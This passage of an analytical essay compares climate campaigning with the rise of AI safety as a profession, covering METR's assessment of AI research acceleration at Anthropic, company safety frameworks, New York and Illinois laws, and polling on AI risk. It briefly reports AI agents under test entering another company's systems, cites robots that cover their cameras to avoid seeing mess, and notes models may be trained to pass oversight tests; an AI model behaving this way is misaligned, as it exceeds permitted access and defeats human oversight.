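The comparison with health care is not decisive. People in Washington who had worked on the health law, especially in the Senate, dismissed HCAN's efforts when Skocpol and a colleague interviewed them. Health reform was also a long-standing Democratic goal that offered identifiable benefits to patients, and Democrats could finish it without Republican votes. Skocpol accepts that the Senate's 60-vote rule and the Democrats from coal and oil states made the climate bill's failure unsurprising. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) adds that most attempts to legislate fail because the political system has so many obstacles.

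In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben objects that designing a bill Congress will pass is at best half the work. He argues that a partial health reform still helps some patients, but after so much delay a small price on carbon would do too little. This is a fair warning against treating any law as a victory, but he doesn't explain how a stronger bill would have won 60 votes.

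Skocpol's figures on party polarisation are harder to dispute. She uses the League of Conservation Voters' scores, which rate members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Ordinary Democratic and Republican voters differed by only 10 to 15 points on environmental spending between the mid-1990s and 2006. Republican politicians had therefore moved well before most of their voters, which Skocpol attributes to business interests, conservative donors and, from 2009, Tea Party activists. The public was already more divided on climate itself. Legal Planet puts the party gap over the threat of climate change at about 25% in 2001 and says it had doubled by 2010.

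USCAP had planned on a moderate deal attracting Republicans, but few Republicans open to such a deal remained in Congress. Better local organisation might have saved some Democratic votes, but it probably could not have made Republicans more willing to compromise. The large climate law that Congress finally passed in 2022 offered subsidies instead of a cap, and no Republican voted for it. Republicans repealed much of it in 2025.

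### What consensus and gloom do in experiments

Many campaigners assumed that people would demand action once they knew that scientists agreed. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by randomly assigning 10,527 people to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

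The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. If answers follow a bell curve, d also shows where the average reader of the message would rank among 100 people in the control group.

| Effect of the 97% message on | d | Rank out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 54th |
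| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

People clearly learned from the message what scientists think. It changed their own beliefs slightly, and its effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no further difference to worry or support. People on the right corrected their estimates slightly more than others because they began further from the true figure. The message therefore didn't divide people along political lines.

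These results may understate the message's effect. Volunteers came largely through social media, about two-thirds had degrees, and their average estimate of the agreement was already 85%. They also read the message only once. Even so, the effect shrinks at every step from knowledge towards policy, which should worry anyone who relies on expert agreement to produce political pressure.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants search pages of numbers for particular combinations and paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

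Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. But people who read these messages finished fewer pages of the tree-planting task, and the messages reduced support for policy among those who doubted climate change.

Some participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience, rather than because fear paralysed them. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and the planting task came last. After the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other exercises seemed to increase planting, which suggests that time mattered a good deal.

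The experiment did not give participants the chance to join a march or phone a legislator, and sitting alone at a computer searching for numbers is a poor substitute for either. The gloom result does show, however, that a message can spread widely online without making people more willing to do something tedious for the cause.

### Strikes, blockades and the reports they cited

In August 2018 the Swedish schoolgirl Greta Thunberg began sitting outside her parliament instead of going to school. That October the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Pupils in many countries copied Thunberg's strike under the name Fridays for Future. When a US congressional committee invited her to testify in 2019, she submitted the IPCC report as her testimony and told the members to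 listen to the scientists.

The report gave the protesters a deadline and a source that politicians had officially accepted, but not all their demands came from it. Extinction Rebellion, a British group that caused disruption by peacefully breaking the law, wanted net zero by 2025, a quarter of a century before the IPCC's date. Swyngedouw would expect campaigns based on expert warnings to ask for targets and technology, and the German strikers did demand dates for net zero and for closing coal plants. But Extinction Rebellion also wanted to shift power over climate policy to a citizens' assembly.

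Both movements attracted newcomers. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked major junctions in London for about ten days. CUSP's *A New Climate Movement?* reports that nearly three-quarters of the protesters surveyed that month recalled attending ten or fewer earlier demonstrations. The strikes in Germany drew up to 1.4 million people at their peak in 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*.

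The best evidence on votes comes from Germany. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county travelled to nearly 4,000 protests. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Green Party's share of the vote rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points. Green support might have been growing anyway in places with more strikers, so the researchers also estimated the effect using rain on the day of the first global strike, which kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. This gave an estimate of 0.43 points, with a wide margin of error.

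The Greens gained by winning voters from other parties, and turnout barely changed. In survey data, the link between local protests and support for the Greens appeared only among parents whose children were about the right age to strike. Children too young to vote may have persuaded their parents.

The ifo Institute's *Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany's 2019–2021 Elections* attributes 0.45 points of the Greens' average gain of 6.3 points, or about 7%, to the climate strikes. The true share could be larger, because a comparison between counties excludes effects that were felt nationwide, such as those of Thunberg's appearances on national television. During 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the most pressing issues rose from about 10% to almost 60%. Few campaigns achieve such a rise in public concern, though the protests may not have caused all of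 it.

The April blockades in London don't seem to have turned the public against the cause. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* followed a nationally representative group of 832 people before, during and after the blockades and found that their environmental concern rose. In a separate experiment with 1,441 people, activists' media made participants more dissatisfied with the government. Other events that month could have contributed to the national rise in concern, including a BBC documentary on climate change presented by David Attenborough.

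Laws followed quickly, but the protests were not the only cause. In June 2019 Britain committed to net zero by 2050. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers to study such a target in October 2018, before the blockades, so the protests may have sped up a process that experts had already started. Germany's government agreed a package of climate measures on 20 September 2019, while huge crowds were striking, with a carbon price starting at €10 a tonne. The Greens, who shared power in many state governments, then used their votes in the upper house to raise it to €25. The strikes plausibly influenced the law in this way, though strikers thought the package far too weak.

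The movement shrank during the pandemic and then lost attention to energy prices and war. Members of new groups such as Last Generation glued themselves to German roads, and according to Green European Journal, the debate was often about their methods rather than the climate. Britain passed harsher laws against disruptive protest in 2022 and 2023. But in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, boiledfrogs reports that news articles about later British protests shifted readers' views only weakly, and more often towards the cause than away from it.

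Policies that people had to pay for were a bigger problem. In 2023 the German government, which now included the Greens, proposed to phase out new gas and oil boilers, and opponents presented this as an attack on ordinary homeowners. The Greens' share of the vote fell from about 15% in 2021 to under 12% in 2025. Before the 2025 election, Fridays for Future called protests in over 140 places, but Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* reports a much smaller crowd in Berlin than in 2021.

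### Where the climate analogy breaks down

Advocates for action on other dangers often use climate policy as a model, usually by proposing a panel like the IPCC. The IPCC works because its members can compare theories with more than a century of temperature records. If experts disagree about whether a danger exists, as many do about human extinction from AI, a panel that needs consensus may report little more than the disagreement. Such a report might be useful to a legislator, but opponents of action could quote it as a reason to wait.

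Action on ozone was also easier because CFCs came from a small group of manufacturers that governments could monitor, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. The most advanced AI systems come from a few companies too, so in this respect AI seems closer to ozone than to climate. But CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, and it could sell the replacements. A company whose whole business is the dangerous product has much less reason to support restrictions on it.

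Climate campaigners were also addressing an audience that had heard the argument for 30 years. Većkalov and colleagues found that the consensus message worked better on people who were less familiar with it, so a message about a newer risk may have larger effects at first. Views on a newer risk may also be less tied to party. In 1990, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Congress on the environment was less than half what it was ten years later.

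The German results depend on German politics. Voters worried about the climate could choose a party that had campaigned on the environment for four decades, and seats in parliament roughly follow each party's share of the vote. Where no party has made a danger a central issue, the same amount of protest might change few votes.

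## How did AI safety become a profession, and whom does it address?

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he decided that such a system might kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For about a decade the field was a small circle of people who argued on blogs and at workshops, supported by academic grants and gifts from technology investors.

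More money came after people in the technology industry read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2015 a new charity, the Future of Life Institute, brought this circle together with leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Two years later they met at Asilomar, in imitation of the genetic engineers who had met there in 1975.

In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot and asked, for example, how to stop it from knocking over a vase to cross the room faster, or from covering its camera so that it sees no mess. A graduate student could run experiments on such questions, and safety research began to look like ordinary computer science.

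AI safety also became a career. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and paid for university posts and training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built safety teams. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded a rival, Anthropic.

METR, a charity in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, began in 2022 as a project inside another charity. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. In November 2023 the British government opened an AI Safety Institute, building on a task force it had funded with £100 million, and the United States announced a smaller one. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

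Companies wrote safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the precautions they will take if they find them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised governments they would do the same. The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, reviews the research for governments. About 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments can comment on drafts, but they don't approve the summary line by line as IPCC governments do.

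Stephen McAleese estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. These figures are rough and depend on whom he counts, but they suggest that the field grew quickly and was still small in 2025.

| Part of the field | Started | Who pays | Who mainly uses the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company safety teams | About 2016 | The companies | Managers deciding whether to release a model |
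| METR | 2022 | Donors, while companies supply access | AI companies and governments |
| Britain's institute | 2023 | Taxpayers | Ministers, officials and companies |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Mainly the British government | Governments |

The last column includes no ordinary citizens, although anyone can read most of what these groups publish. METR's website lists a partnership with the British institute and technical help for the European Union's AI office. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI. Such an assessment might interest many people, but they would need someone to explain what to do about it.

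### One evaluation, from data to decision

In 2026 METR tried to find out how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up the company's research. AI systems could help build better ones, which would then help even more, a loop that specialists call recursive self-improvement. Progress could then become too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it.

METR's researchers worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of METR's account of the process in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

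The main measurement uses an index that combines the scores from many tests, so that researchers can compare models on one scale. The speed at which the index rises is the pace of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after:

19 ÷ 10 = 1.9

METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

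METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that number. It was confident that the acceleration did not simply come from Anthropic increasing its computing power faster than before. In casual polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because faster work by individuals does not necessarily speed up a company by the same amount.

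There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and much research is not. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities of publicly available models in this area are also getting harder to measure.

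METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

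That is a reasonable worry, and it leaves the public unable to verify the conclusion. It also makes Anthropic's involvement in the answer more important.

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for this danger. One way to reach it is for the company to make, or expect to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the pace had risen "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold.

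METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in a document for prospective shareholders but found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. METR does not deserve all the credit, because Anthropic had its own data and had warned investors on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold.

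Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes plans that include recording critical development work, watching for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing models more thoroughly. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei had also decided to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. METR's findings may have contributed to the delay, but the timing alone is not enough to show that they did.

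### What could a citizen do with it?

A nurse in Ohio who reads that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to might be alarmed, but she can't check the figure. She also doesn't know whether a doubling is dangerous, or whether a 1.5-fold increase would have been, because Anthropic chose the threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes since the last report, so the company can also move it. Anthropic, a private firm in which she has no vote, then decides what happens next.

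Investors were better placed because they learned of the declaration nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading and could decide whether to buy. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the sale raised $81 billion, a record for such a sale.

The nurse might still write to her senator. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should use its legal powers to demand everything Anthropic knows about the acceleration. This gives the nurse a specific body to write to and a decision it could make, as the successful nuclear campaigns did for their supporters. METR's work provides a factual basis for the demand, but a journalist had to formulate it. Unless someone turns such work into a request, most people have little reason to read past the headline.

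### Four complaints about the profession

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes a cleaning robot's task as given and discusses how to make the robot do it properly. By that standard, a system that follows its owner's orders perfectly is safe even if the orders are to replace half the staff. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected that technical work of this kind cannot settle on whose terms AI should be safe. METR's assessment, for example, measures how fast Anthropic is automating its research but does not address whether a company should be free to do so.

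A defender can answer that a test has to be narrow to give a clear result, and that other parts of the field cover a wider range of risks. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, also covers jobs, privacy and bias. Losing control of AI would also be a political disaster as well as a technical one. These points defend the tests well, but they do little to justify letting the companies decide what score is acceptable, since that decision involves a choice about values.

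Critics also point out that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. A technical researcher who leaves METR may well look for her next job at one of these companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts told Reuters they were worried because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Both companies had also sought a good deal of control over what reviewers could publish. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

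METR's record is the best answer to the charge of capture. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November, METR said the public August report understated the acceleration.

Access has improved as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have desks and company computers at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic could presumably withdraw this access. A company that disliked METR's reports could also choose a more lenient reviewer, even if those reports were honest.

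A third group of critics thinks the field has neglected people whom AI already harms. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Two years earlier Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru and others argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people like Williams, and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

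People who work on catastrophic risks reply that both problems deserve attention, and that nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. That is partly fair, but donors did choose to spend heavily on one of the two problems. The face recognition study suggests a more useful reply, because it was an evaluation that gave critics a number to repeat and companies to name. In June 2020, during the huge protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The measurements had been public for two years by then. The companies seem to have acted on them only because of the protests, but the protesters would have had a weaker case against these products without the measurements.

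The last complaint is that AI safety specialists have mostly pursued an inside strategy, under the low public attention that Culpepper thinks suits business best, and so have not drawn on the energy of people who are angry about AI for other reasons. The usual reply is that testing has to come first, because legislators can hardly limit a danger nobody can measure, and protesters need something specific to object to.

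Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts part of both arguments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that the science of losing control of AI is still very young, with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human oversight. Companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. She therefore thinks it premature to talk of auditors "verifying" that a company is safe, and wants the evidence in the open so that others can argue about it and agree on standards. Redacted reports do little for that purpose, because a few experts form a judgement and everyone else is asked to trust it. That approach did not work well with the sheep farmers in Cumbria.

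### Promises that nobody could enforce

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. Many specialists considered this the most serious commitment any AI company had made. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped the promise. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

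The argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, keeping the promise would have meant giving up far more. No regulator had to approve the change, and no voters had been counting on the promise in a way that could hurt the company. Specialists complained, but the new version took effect. The remaining commitments are largely goals that Anthropic both sets and assesses. For example, it reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an improvement to its internal safety testing in October, almost three months early.

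Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that a company can still hold back without a binding promise. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's share prospectus as meaning that it would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, by at least six weeks, a real competitive setback in an industry where, by Amodei's account, a few months often separate the leading American companies. However, Amodei decided how long the delay would last, and he still considers a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

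The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and courts can't enforce it. Anthropic brought in METR about two weeks later, but Amodei had already promised to do so on 12 September, so little of the credit belongs to the accord.

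Amodei himself now asks for legislation that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they found unacceptable. This is an odd position for the head of a company that had withdrawn its own promise to pause nine months earlier, but it is consistent if he believes restraint works only when rivals share it.

### What two states put into law

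New York and Illinois provide the best evidence that professional work can lead to binding rules. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits.

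Legislators could base these requirements on existing practice. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and groups such as METR had shown that outsiders could examine a company's claims, so it was hard to argue that publication or outside review was impossible. The marine scientists Haas studied influenced policy in much the same way, by having an answer ready when governments wanted one. A campaign that only frightened people would have left the drafters with much more to work out.

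The New York law also shows how a bill can be weakened after most people have stopped watching, much as Culpepper would have expected. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, and forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied the governor, who negotiated changes before she signed. Those changes cut the fines by nine-tenths and removed the ban.

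Even the weaker law gives an ordinary person a little recourse. If the nurse lived in New York and suspected a company of hiding an accident, she could complain to the attorney general, whom she helps elect. But she would have no grounds for complaint under the law if she thought Anthropic was automating its research too fast, as long as the company had published its plan and followed it.

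## Have expert warnings and AI incidents changed public opinion?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to every AI laboratory. The institute asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but no large laboratory stopped training such systems.

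In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the March letter, it contained no demands of AI companies.

In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Unlike the earlier texts, the statement gave the public a say, but it didn't explain how anyone would establish that the public had agreed.

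The next warnings came from inside the companies. In July 2026, employees published an open letter about the speed of AI development, called "Pacing the Frontier". That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators to work within the companies, an agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

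In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but earlier warnings still seem to have made less of an impression. In worldwide Google data up to September 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement, from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered Adam Raine's suicide.

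### Opinion had already shifted

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, as TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* reported. That is the largest jump in the series, and both of the 2023 warnings came during that period. In the same months, millions of people first tried ChatGPT or discovered that their children were using it for homework, so the warnings may account for only a small part of the change.

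The national figure has hardly moved since then. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) put it at about half in August 2026, although young adults had become more concerned, particularly about jobs.

Most Americans also saw AI as a possible danger to humanity about two weeks before the extinction statement came out. Reuters and Ipsos polled more than 4,400 adults between 9 and 15 May 2023. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reports that 61% agreed AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed.

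Support for caution was already high before 2026. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. That December, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. With about four in five people already in favour of caution, few are left for another warning to persuade, so any effect would have to show up in how strongly people feel or what they do.

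### Readings from before and after

A poll can show a change in opinion only if it repeats an earlier question. Our World in Data notes that comparable figures on AI over many years are rare, because most surveys ask a question only once. Besides the sources already named, the repeated American questions in the table come from CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI*, Gallup (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

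| Question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52%, August 2023 | About half, August 2026 |
| Worried about increased use of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | 68%, 2023 | 73%, June 2026 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56%, late 2023 | 63%, December 2025 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
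| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025; 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

Quinnipiac's question is the most useful because its last two polls, six months apart, were taken before and after the employees' letter, the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The share expecting more harm than good did not rise between those polls. It had risen by 11 points in the year before, partly because undecided people formed an opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. People might come to fear extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily lives, so this question could miss part of the warnings' effect.

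The Reuters/Ipsos series on society began in March 2026, and The Straits Times reports that September's 39% was its highest reading so far. The rise since August is too small to mean much. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

A comparison of two polls contains the sampling error of both. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference is:

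2.7 × √2 = 3.8 points

A rise of 3 points could therefore be either chance or a real change, and several more monthly polls would help to settle which. Because the August poll came after the break-in, the comparison can show at most the effect of September's news.

Differences between pollsters' questions can look like changes in public opinion. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. These figures don't show that people became less worried over a summer of alarming news, because they come from different surveys. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the second poll. NORC interviewed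 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September, from a panel it had recruited at random. They could answer "too fast", "about right" or "too slow".

Publication dates can also mislead. In November 2026, newspapers reported that fears about AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* gives the interview dates as 7 to 21 April, before any of the summer's events. The 2026 survey was also the first to include specific questions on AI.

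### What the extinction polls asked

In 2026, estimates of the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Most of this variation probably comes from differences in the survey questions.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | AI brings a high risk of extinction | 33% |
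| Politico/Public First, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | 37% |
| The same poll | As above, or the risk is moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The highest figure, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes from asking about concern. People who think extinction is very unlikely may still say they are concerned, because it would be so terrible. Questions about concern can also give very different results. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Logically, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone, since AI is a technology, but people may not think of AI when they hear a general question. Quinnipiac's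 poll was almost entirely about AI.

The news website Politico paid for the largest international comparison. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, reports a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought it almost certain. The figure for Americans was 17%, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11%.

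Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of American respondents were almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). However, some of the 26% may think of the risk roughly as they think of a car accident. Leaving out that whole group gives 37%, and neither total is obviously the right one to use.

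Politico also asked whether AI development should continue. In each country, 45–51% chose the answer that AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause, while 31–40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue for the benefits. Each answer combined a policy with a reason for it, which may have put off people who liked one but not the other. The poll is good evidence that Europeans and Canadians share American worries. But the interviews began the day after Amodei's essay, with no earlier round for comparison, so the poll can't show that the September warnings caused those worries.

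Claims about public worry over loss of control conflict. One account says the share of people who worry about it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. The first claim can't be traced to a survey question, so there is no way to check whether the 67% and 36% figures came from the same wording. A fall that large would also be out of line with the repeated questions on AI, none of which showed a fall of more than a few points. It could have come from counting different answers, since the gap between 63% and 37% in Politico's single poll is about as large.

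The claim that concern has held steady is more believable, but it doesn't rest on one repeated question either. Trippenbach and colleagues take the 60% from various polls, including Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, which interviewed more than 10,000 people in five countries, all in June 2025. They also cite a study in which concern about AI harms declined. On the narrower question of AI ending the human race, YouGov found more concern later in 2025 than in March. Most people probably do say they are worried when pollsters ask directly about losing control of AI, and there is no good evidence that this worry has collapsed.

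### Jobs, data centres and other causes

Even a clear rise in public concern after September 2026 would have been hard to attribute to the warnings, because other events could also have caused it. CNA describes a wave of job cuts that companies linked to AI, including the software firm Intuit's plan to lay off 17% of its staff. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, 53% worried that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

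Worry about AI taking jobs seems to affect what people think about AI in general. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. This is only a correlation, and some people may be pessimistic about everything.

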